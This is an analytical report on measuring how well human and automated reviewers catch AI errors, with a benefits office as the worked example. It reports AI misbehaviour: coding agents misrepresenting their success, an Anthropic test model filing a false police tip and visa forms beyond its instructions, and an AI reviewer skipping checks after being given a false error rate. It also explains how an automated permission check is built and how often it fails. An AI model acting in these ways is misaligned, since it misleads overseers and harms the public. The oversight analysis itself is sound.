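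The office can start by sorting the agent's actions by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. If only irreversible actions needed approval, prompts might be rare. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, which would mean about eight prompts for every 1,000 actions. But nearly half of the actions studied were in software engineering, and a benefits agent would probably need more prompts. The office should count a suspended payment as irreversible even though the software has an undo button.

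An administrator should then fix the approval settings so that a provider's new default can't change them. If a product doesn't allow this, the analyst can record the number of prompts and refusals each week. A sudden drop from 300 prompts to 10 would reveal that a setting had changed, even if nobody had read the notice.

The office could also try its own automated check and require human approval only for the actions that pass it. If the check stopped more than 40% of the wrong actions, the error rate among those that passed would fall from 5% to below 3%, and a $3 human prompt would no longer be worth its cost for a $200 action. This assumes that caseworkers would still catch half of the remaining errors, although those may be harder to spot. The office would have to measure on its own cases what share of wrong actions the check stops.

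The same goes for the caseworkers' catch rate. If 5% of actions are wrong and each wrong action loses $200, a $3 approval prompt pays for itself only if caseworkers stop at least 30% of the wrong actions. If they did no better than the people in Anthropic's experiment, each prompt would prevent an average of only $1.36 in losses.

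## Staffing human review and measuring what it catches

The 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment comes from one prompt per person. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, while Anthropic's automated check blocked it in 937, or 89%.

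Testers also did worse as a session went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. The testers may have been tired, but after 50 harmless prompts they also had good reason to expect another, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. The testers were also working outside their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command deleted files. A caseworker who knows the families involved would probably review more carefully, and the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found much weaker automation bias among experts doing their real work.

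The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly answers this objection by reporting that an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in employees' sessions. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these objections to explain, but the 13.6% is a poor guide to what caseworkers would catch in benefits files.

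### Adding a person to an automated check

The results also show how much the testers would have added if every command had gone to both a person and the automated check:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check caught alone. If the testers had missed commands independently of the check, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 it allowed. They stopped six, and chance alone would produce a number that low less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that some of the commands the check missed also looked harmless to the testers.

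The benefits office's idea is to run its own automated check and send a caseworker only the actions that pass. In the experiment, testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so an office that assumes its caseworkers will catch the same share of errors in both groups is probably too optimistic.

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people give more thought to one large decision than to dozens of small ones. However, these rates don't measure how many problems users catch, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

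A caseworker might therefore review one plan to suspend payments to 80 families more carefully than 80 separate prompts, and notice that the deadline the families missed fell on a public holiday. But someone would still have to open the individual files to find out that the system had misread one family's payslip.

### Whether belief in a better system reduces effort

If reviewers put in less effort when they think a system is good, an office could lower its catch rate just by telling them the provider's 98% figure. In Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, recruiters with no AI spent 20.2 seconds on each application. Those who knew their system was 75% accurate spent 9 to 10 seconds longer, while those with an 85% accurate system spent about as long as those with no AI. The stronger system therefore didn't make recruiters work less than they would have alone. The number of clicks hardly differed,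 so the extra time didn't go into opening more sections of each application.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates that recruiters made about 72% of decisions correctly with no AI, 75% with the weaker system and 74% with the stronger one. The difference between the two systems could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On the ten-point scale that included confidence, the p-value was 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the time result.

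Collins also points out that the instructions varied in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the better system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have caused the difference between the groups. Too much trust was also only part of the problem. Recruiters with the 85% system did worse than the system would have done alone, and those who knew that their system was almost always right still followed it only about 85% of the time.

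*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how a reviewer's belief about the error rate affects its checking, though the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than a person. The model checked 40 short financial briefs, 12 of which contained a planted wrong figure, and could look up nine lines in company filings for each brief. It caught all 12 errors when its instructions gave the true error rate of 30%. When they gave a rate of 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed nine of the 12.

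Like the benefits manager, the reviewer had reasoned correctly from a wrong number. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600). A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. The reviewer still missed seven of the 12 errors, and in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

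People may not follow such a calculation faithfully. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants corrected an AI's entries in tables of emissions data, and whether the AI was accurate on the first three screens made no clear difference to how they treated its entries on the next seven. Three screens may be too few to change anyone's mind about a system. The study seems to be the 2,784-person experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

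Telling people that advice comes from an AI may matter less than whether the advice is right. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues labeled some human-written advice as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made people less accurate whichever label it carried.

The same paper describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops are far larger than the automation bias rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in *What is Human in Judgment?*, so a figure from one task doesn't reliably predict the figure for another. The smaller drop among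 very experienced readers is also a reason for the benefits office to assign review to experienced caseworkers.

Belief therefore seems to affect how long people check, but its effect on what they catch is less certain. Correcting the belief takes little effort, and the Safety Report lists accurate expectations among the possible remedies for automation bias. The office could tell its reviewers that 9.5% of paper results are wrong instead of repeating the 98%. Overconfidence also tends to do more harm than excessive caution. In Lijo's model, when losses include the harm from missed errors, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses almost five times as much as one who thinks they are ten times more common.

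### Why rare errors are easy to miss

A reviewer who knows how reliable a good system is can still miss its errors because they are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. The students knew how common these cells were. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of these cells on average, and they missed a smaller share when the cells were more common.

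Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabeled images showed cancerous cells. Users also saw images with known answers, mixed in with the unlabeled ones, and got feedback on those. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some users and 50% for others.

With 20%, users missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabeled images. With 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the unlabeled images were equally likely to be cancerous in both cases. This is good evidence that people's expectations change what they catch. But these expectations were about the images, not an AI system, and the users were competing for small prizes.

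In the benefits office only 5% of results are wrong, so the effect could be stronger there than in either experiment. The effect would also reduce the benefit of a more accurate system, because reviewers would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

More reviewers don't always solve this. If each of three reviewers catches a share *c* of errors independently, the chance that a majority catches a given error is

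c³ + 3c²(1 − c).

The majority catches 65% when *c* is 60%, but only 35% when *c* is 40%, which is less than one reviewer would catch alone. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in the students' data, where at 10% prevalence adding votes increased the share of cancerous cells missed. An office with weak reviewers should therefore let any one of them stop a case. Three reviewers at 40% would then catch 78%, but they would also raise more false alarms.

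### One operator in place of two

Companies may also remove reviewers, as Uber did in its self-driving car tests. On March 18, 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

Uber decided in fall 2017 to phase out the second operator, or co-pilot, and this operator began working alone on October 25. The *Operations Factors Factual Report*, from the federal investigation, describes the co-pilot's job as spotting abnormal driving, calling out road signs, helping to navigate and communicating with the base.

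The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined video from inside the car. The operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down toward the center console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and back at the road about one second before it. The software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also didn't engage emergency braking, so the operator was the last safeguard.

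The operator's belief in the system could explain some of her inattention. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. In 33 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car. But people also look away because they are bored. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that, according to police, the operator had likely been streaming a television show.

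There is less evidence that belief in the system explains the managers' decision. The factual report's passage on the change gives no reason for it. Managers may have thought the software had become good enough, but they may also have wanted to save money, since one operator per car lets the same staff test up to twice as many cars. Or they may have thought the co-pilot's work was unnecessary, because a lone operator could record unusual events with one or two touches on a tablet.

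Uber still required operators to keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls, which suggests that its managers didn't trust the car to drive unsupervised, but they may have trusted the operator too much. Uber had a policy of randomly checking logs and in-car video, according to IEEE Spectrum, but could not show investigators any record of phone checks. When operators worked in pairs, Uber had also encouraged them to report colleagues who broke the safety rules, but an operator working alone had no colleague present to report violations.

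Transport Topics reports that the NTSB identified causes ranging from the operator's inattention to ineffective oversight. Nobody can know whether a co-pilot would have prevented the crash. The case is weak evidence that confidence in an AI system leads to staffing cuts, but stronger evidence that organizations have to check the human reviewers they rely on.

### How many reviewers the office needs

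Suppose that a benefits caseworker takes 6 minutes to review a case and has 120 hours a month for reviews after leave, training and other duties. One caseworker can then review 1,200 cases a month, so reviewing all 10,000 takes 8.3 people, or nine in practice. If the reviewers catch half of the wrong results, they find 250 of the 500 errors. Reviewing a 20% random sample takes two people, who find 50 errors at the same catch rate.

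The catch rate also changes which plan makes sense. The office's earlier sums assumed that a check always finds the error, and full review then saved $40,000 a month. At a catch rate of 50%, with the same $6 per check and $200 per undetected error, full review loses money:

| Cases reviewed each month | People | Errors caught | Cost of checking | Losses prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
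| Random 20% | 2 | 50 | $12,000 | $10,000 | −$2,000 |
| 4,000 on paper | 4 | 190 | $24,000 | $38,000 | +$14,000 |
| All 10,000 | 9 | 250 | $60,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |

Full review pays for itself only if caseworkers catch more than 60% of errors, while reviewing the paper applications pays for itself if they catch more than 32%. The random sample loses a little money but provides information about online applications. A second review of every paper case would cost another $24,000 and prevent $19,000 of losses if the second reader caught half of the remaining 190 errors. The office would do better to spend that money on a more thorough first review.

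Two people could instead glance at all 10,000 cases, for about 86 seconds each. Lijo's model, which comes from the theory of searching for a hidden target, gives the chance of finding an error in *V* minutes as

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If 6 minutes finds half of the errors, *κ* is about 8.7 minutes. A glance of 86 seconds then finds 15% of them, or 77 errors, compared with 50 from the careful 20% sample. But if the first minute of every review goes on opening the file, the glances find only about 30. The office can settle this by timing a few reviews.

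### How weak review makes a system look reliable

Suppose the office chooses the 20% sample. Its monthly report will show 50 corrected errors in 10,000 cases, a recorded error rate of 0.5%. The provider promised 2%, so the system appears to make a quarter as many errors as promised.

An analyst may notice that caseworkers checked only 2,000 cases and calculate a rate of 2.5% instead. That still seems to support the provider's claim, and it would be the same if nine people had reviewed everything. To estimate the true rate, the analyst has to allow for the errors that reviewers missed:

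true error rate ≈ errors found / (cases checked × catch rate) = 50 / (2,000 × 0.5) = 5%.

A manager who sees only the recorded error rate of 0.5% may conclude that two reviewers are more than enough. If one leaves and nobody fills the position, the other will check 1,200 cases and find about 30 errors. The recorded rate will fall to 0.3%, and the system will seem to have improved.

The error rate measured in medical records can depend heavily on the reviewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues, in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of them. Either figure could be misleading, since the clinicians may have missed errors and the automated reviewer may have flagged harmless wording. In another study the paper describes, changing the definition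 of an error lowered the measured rate on 100 notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The formula for the true error rate requires a catch rate, which an office can measure by planting errors:

1. Take cases that experienced caseworkers have already decided blind, so that the right answer is known. Change names and dates so that nobody recognizes them.
2. Attach a wrong result to each one. Copy the kinds of error that the audit found, such as seven wrongful approvals for every three wrongful refusals.
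3. Mix these cases into the ordinary queue. Tell reviewers that the queue contains planted errors, but not which cases they are.
4. Make sure that a planted result can't take effect, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. Count the planted errors that reviewers stop, and also the correct results they wrongly overturn.

If reviewers stop 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate is 40% to 60%. The recorded error rate of 2.5% then corresponds to a true rate of roughly 4.2% to 6.2%, before allowing for chance in the number of real errors found. Even this wide range excludes the provider's figure of 2%.

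Planting all 100 errors in one month would distort the result. Two reviewers who check 2,000 ordinary cases that month see about 100 real errors, so another 100 would raise the error rate they see from 5% to 9.5%. Because of the prevalence effect, they would probably then catch a larger share of errors than usual. Planting 20 a month for five months raises the rate only to 5.9%.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. In Lijo's experiments, the AI reviewer caught 89% of wrong figures taken from another company's accounts, which left a duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds. The safest choice is to reuse real mistakes by the system that the reviewers haven't seen.

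An office that doesn't want to plant errors can have two people review the same cases separately. The share of the first reviewer's finds that the second also caught is an estimate of the second's catch rate. Anthropic's results can be used to test this method because the true number of dangerous commands, 1,053, is known. The testers stopped 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, which suggests a catch rate of 14.6%, slightly above the true 13.6%. They stopped 143 in all, so the method estimates the total number of dangerous commands as 143 × 937 / 137, or 978. When reviewers tend to miss the same cases, the method overestimates their catch rates and underestimates the number of errors the system makes.

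Telling reviewers what they missed may also improve their work. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". A planted error could have the same effect without harming a family. But the office shouldn't use the results to punish individuals, because caseworkers who fear missing a planted error can protect themselves by querying everything.

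### AI systems as reviewers

Some UK business leaders already use one AI system to check another, according to research by the company GWI reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). In the same research, 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. That figure doesn't show whether AI checking missed the errors or the leaders hadn't checked at all.

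An AI reviewer could save a benefits office a lot of work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates one for SNAP, the US food assistance program. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that human reviewers correct 80% of those. If those rates applied to all 500 of the office's errors, the AI would flag 400 of them, along with 100 correct cases. One caseworker could check the 500 flagged cases in 50 hours and correct 320 errors, while nine people reviewing every case would find fewer.

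These percentages are assumptions, and the first is the most doubtful if the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI reviewer reads the same scanned payslips as the eligibility system and misreads many of them in the same way. If it flags 80% of the online errors but only 20% of the paper ones, it finds 172 of the 500 errors. The office would then record an error rate of 1.7%, which again seems to confirm the provider's claim.

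*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that AI models trained on similar data are likely to share biases, while the errors of varied human reviewers partly cancel out. The concern is reasonable, but human errors don't always cancel out either, as the students' votes on blood cells showed. A model from another company might help, but the office would probably gain more by giving the reviewer different evidence, such as employers' wage records, because no reviewer can recover a figure that is illegible in the scan.

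AI reviewers also have trouble noticing missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by Chen and colleagues, reports that AI models caught planted additions to an answer key six to seven times more often than planted omissions. An AI reviewer might therefore question a suspicious payslip but overlook a missing one.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%, which is compatible with the 11% it missed in the experiment. The test could not include failures that nobody noticed, because employees had refused these actions or someone had flagged them afterward.

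Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the check so that the agent can't use them to get a bad action approved. The benefits office could likewise hide the eligibility system's explanations from its AI reviewer. It should also leave the provider's 98% figure out of the reviewer's instructions, given how Lijo's reviewer reacted to a false error rate.

Before relying on an AI reviewer, the office can run it on the 460 applications caseworkers have already decided. If it flags 18 of the 23 wrong results, its catch rate is probably between 58% and 90%. Caseworkers should still review some cases that it doesn't flag. In the SNAP simulation, a combination of AI flags and ordinary review depended less on how well the AI detected errors.

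The test may also show that an AI reviewer isn't worth having. In another of Lijo's experiments, a cheap model drafted 20 briefs and a stronger one checked every line without finding anything to correct. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the briefs alone.

### Running the review team

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that people who oversee AI agents should have the expertise to judge the output and should not benefit from approving it. It also proposes that managers remove targets for the number of cases reviewed and rotate people between tasks. These proposals fit the evidence that very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, and that testers caught less after 50 prompts.

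The paper also suggests tracking how often reviewers disagree with the AI. A fall in disagreement is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the office's reviewers used to correct 2.5% of the results they checked and now correct 1%. The system's error rate may have fallen from 5% to 2% while reviewers still catch half of the errors, or it may still be 5% while reviewers now catch only a fifth. Planting errors can show which happened, because reviewers would catch about half of the planted errors in the first case and a fifth in the second.

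Four reviewers look like a sensible start for the benefits office. They have 480 hours a month, and the paper applications take 400. The remaining 80 hours are enough for 160 blind checks at half an hour each, spread across online applications and paper cases that a colleague has already reviewed. The office also needs reviewers to record what they find. If a caseworker corrects a wrongful refusal without recording it, the analyst will count the case as one the system got right.

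## Recognizing and reporting incidents

If a caseworker corrects a wrongful refusal without reporting it, the family gets its money but the office doesn't learn of the error. An error becomes an incident report only if someone notices it, attributes it to the AI system, judges it serious enough to mention, records it, and passes the record to someone who can act on it. Some errors are lost at each step. If 70% got through each of the five steps, only about 17% would be reported, or 84 of the benefits office's 500 errors a month.

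### How beliefs stop a report

| Step | Belief that can stop the report | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The system fails by crashing or refusing | Nobody questions a well-written letter that uses last year's income limit |
| Attribute | The system works, so the fault lies elsewhere | A supervisor blames the applicant for sending a poor scan |
| Judge | A corrected error does no harm | A caseworker fixes a refusal before the letter goes out and forgets it |
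| Record | Someone else keeps track | Caseworkers assume that the software logs their corrections |
| Pass on | The provider must already know | The analyst files the report and contacts nobody |

In the belief audit, the office's director named a day offline as the worst likely failure. By that standard, a month with 500 wrong results and no outage has no incidents. AI agents can also give a confident summary that hides a failure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, or roughly 170. A user who expects a failed task to end in an error message could easily count those sessions as successes.

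A case involving ordinary software clearly shows the danger of blaming the user. From 1999, Britain's Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible, and courts convicted more than 900 of them. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Sub-postmasters who rang the helpline recalled being told that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office also had money and a reputation to protect, so sincere trust in the software only partly explains why it blamed sub-postmasters.

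Staff who dislike a system can make the opposite mistake and blame it for an applicant's typing error. Either way, a caseworker looking at a single file is badly placed to judge what caused an error or how serious it is. One misread payslip is trivial on its own, and only someone who sees the whole month's corrections can tell that it was one of 190.

### How much goes unreported

There are few good figures on how many deployers have a procedure for AI incidents. Company surveys mostly cover whether failures happened, and an organization that doesn't record failures could sincerely answer no. In Workiva's survey, for example, 26% of executives reported errors that had reached the board or outsiders.

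Public databases record a small share of incidents. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press coverage. The hypothetical benefits office makes more than twice that many errors in a month, and journalists would report few of them.

Medicine has better evidence, because researchers can compare incident reports with patients' records. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, made this comparison and estimated that hospitals' systems had captured 14% of harmful events among Medicare patients. Beliefs about what counts as an incident seem to have mattered a great deal. According to hospital administrators, staff probably hadn't considered roughly six in ten of the events reportable. About another quarter were the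 kind of event staff usually reported but hadn't in that case.

Other studies found even lower reporting. David Classen and colleagues (2011) used several methods and found 393 adverse events among 795 patients at three hospitals. The hospitals' voluntary reports included four of them. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies for *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that 94% of reactions went unreported in the median study.

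These rates can't be applied directly to AI. Software can log every output automatically, which should make reporting easier. But staff may notice an even smaller share of the errors, because a family that wrongly receives a payment looks like any other satisfied applicant, while a patient who has a bad reaction is visibly ill.

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how it learns of them. In June 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published about ten months of crash reports for cars with driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes, but it also had more such cars on the road than most makers. The agency warned against ranking companies by these counts, partly because some cars send crash data to their maker automatically, while other makers rely on customer complaints. A company with good logging can therefore look more dangerous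 than one that learns of few of its crashes.

How people assign blame may distort the medical-device reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects. *More than Algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examined 266 of these reports, all involving devices that use machine learning. Only 7% described a problem with how people used the device, but those reports were about four times as likely as the others to involve harm. The reports don't show whether such problems are rare but dangerous, or whether people report their own mistakes only when someone gets hurt.

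Official error rates can also be too low because somebody benefits from a low number. US states have to check a random sample of their SNAP food assistance cases and report how many payments were wrong. The Agriculture Department published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 after finding problems with the data from 42 of 53 state agencies. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle allegations that their reviewers, on a consultant's advice, had tried to remove errors from the sample. Most of the errors were human, but an office whose budget depends on its AI system looking accurate would be similarly tempted to hide errors.

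### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which two organizations had a record of an incident but neither read it for ten weeks. Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, at 11:27 p.m., the model reached a Philadelphia police page about a real unsolved homicide. It filled in and submitted the tip form, leaving the name and contact fields empty. The tip described "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

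Anthropic ran the model itself, so it was both provider and deployer. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive". They did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Whoever wrote the instructions seems to have assumed that the list covered the harmful actions, or that the model would recognize any others. But submitting a form, which is harmless on a shop's website, can waste detectives' time on a police website.

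Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing old test records in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving scenarios it considered lower-risk, including this one, until last. That order was reasonable, since the company's models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. But it meant that Anthropic's mistaken belief about this scenario's risk delayed the discovery of the mistake. Reading a few records from every kind of test at the start would have been an easy precaution, although a small sample could still have missed this incident.

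| Date | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip. The police site stores it, and the notification email goes to spam | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds the tip in its test records and stops the test | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic notifies the police, by the police's account | 81 |
| October 8 | The two meet, and officers find the tip in their records. Anthropic dates its disclosure to this day | 82 |
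| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police had little chance of attributing the tip to an AI model. They told reporters they had been unaware of it until Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The cause was clear from Anthropic's test record as soon as someone read it. Most of the delay therefore passed before anyone noticed the incident, and the other nine days were spent passing the information on.

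Those nine days are harder to defend than the 72. Anthropic said it shared the finding as soon as it finished its technical review. It may have wanted to confirm that the form had gone through. But it was certain enough on September 28 to stop the test, and a short preliminary warning would have let officers look for the tip that day. The police called the overall delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal, and that was true in Philadelphia, where no detective received the tip. Novaknown objects that a police spam filter limited the damage, not anything Anthropic had built. This is a fair reason not to treat the outcome as evidence that the test was safe. But police departments expect false tips from people, so the filter was probably not the last safeguard.

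According to press reports cited by Novaknown, Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody processed them. If someone at Anthropic had read the tip in July, the company might have checked its other tests for live forms before the August applications were submitted.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It has moved some public tests offline or stopped running them, and is changing how it trains its models. It also built a tool that blocked every case in the report when the company tested it. Blocking known cases is a sensible minimum, but it is weak evidence that the tool would stop a new kind of failure. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure in a statement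 quoted by Bot Mutiny but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### What the EU will require of deployers

The EU's AI Act turns several of the five steps into legal duties. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include public authorities' use of AI to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. An office like this one in an EU city would therefore be the deployer of a high-risk system. Besides assigning oversight to competent staff, Article 26 requires such a deployer to:

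- follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system on that basis;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions;
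- tell the provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

A serious incident is a failure that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Because the definition includes indirect harm, a failure can still count as a serious incident when a caseworker approved the wrong result.

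Article 73 sets deadlines for the provider's report to the authority. The usual limit is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The clock can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the provider has less time to report if the deployer is slow to email it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add details later. Anthropic could have handled the nine days in September and October this way.

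One family's misread payslip would probably not count as a serious incident. But if a system wrongly refused applicants of one ethnic group twice as often as others, that might count, because it could breach laws against discrimination. The office would learn of such a pattern only by comparing error rates between groups. Since the reporting duty begins when a deployer identifies an incident, an office that looks less closely will have less to report, which gives it an incentive not to look. The separate duty to monitor limits this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the Act sets no minimum number of cases to check.

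The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have taken effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that duties for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys or medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, and the amendment clarified which ones qualify, so a deployer should ask its provider when the product first went on sale.

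Since August 2025, Article 55 has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Their reports don't replace a deployer's, because a model developer usually can't see that a city office misread a payslip.

### US rules for deployers and developers

The United States has no general law requiring organizations to report AI failures. Existing rules vary by sector and by who has to report, and several predate modern AI.

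| Rule | Who has to act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Monitor performance, keep human oversight, offer appeals, and stop using systems that don't comply |
| FDA medical device reporting | Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities | Report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days |
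| NHTSA's standing general order | Manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles that the order names | Report certain crashes |
| SNAP quality control | State agencies | Check a random sample of cases and report payment errors |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |

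The last two rules have attracted a lot of attention, but they would not require a benefits office to report anything, because they concern dangers such as a model helping someone build a weapon rather than wrong decisions about rent money. The FDA rule covers only medical devices, so it does not apply to tools such as the model that double-booked patients. Federal agencies must also give staff a way to report outputs that violate the neutrality principles in Memorandum M-26-04.

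Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, took a broader approach and gave deployers 90 days to tell the attorney general if they discovered that a high-risk system had caused algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, and a deployer there should check the current text before relying on any summary.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. The ruling still applies whether a person or a program made the mistake. Hearings and appeals also give the office information about errors, which it can combine with its own review.

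### Estimating the errors nobody saw

Suppose the office reviews a random 20% of last month's decisions and finds 50 errors. Appeals reveal 40, and four errors appear on both lists. Staff have therefore seen 50 + 40 − 4 = 86 different errors. To estimate how many there were in all, the analyst can use the same calculation as for two reviewers, which ecologists developed for counting fish:

total errors ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 50 × 40 / 4 = 500,

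where *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers on the two lists and *m* is the number on both. Review found four of the 40 errors that appeals revealed, or 10%, so its 50 errors should be about a tenth of the total. That leaves 500 − 86 = 414 errors that neither review nor appeals found.

The estimate is rough because the overlap is only four. A standard correction for small samples, (51 × 41 / 5) − 1, gives 417. The 95% Wilson interval for review's 10% runs from about 4% to 23%, which puts the total between roughly 220 and 1,260. Even the bottom of that range is above the 200 errors a month implied by the provider's 98%. If the system stays the same and six months of data show the same pattern, the range narrows to about 350 to 730 a month.

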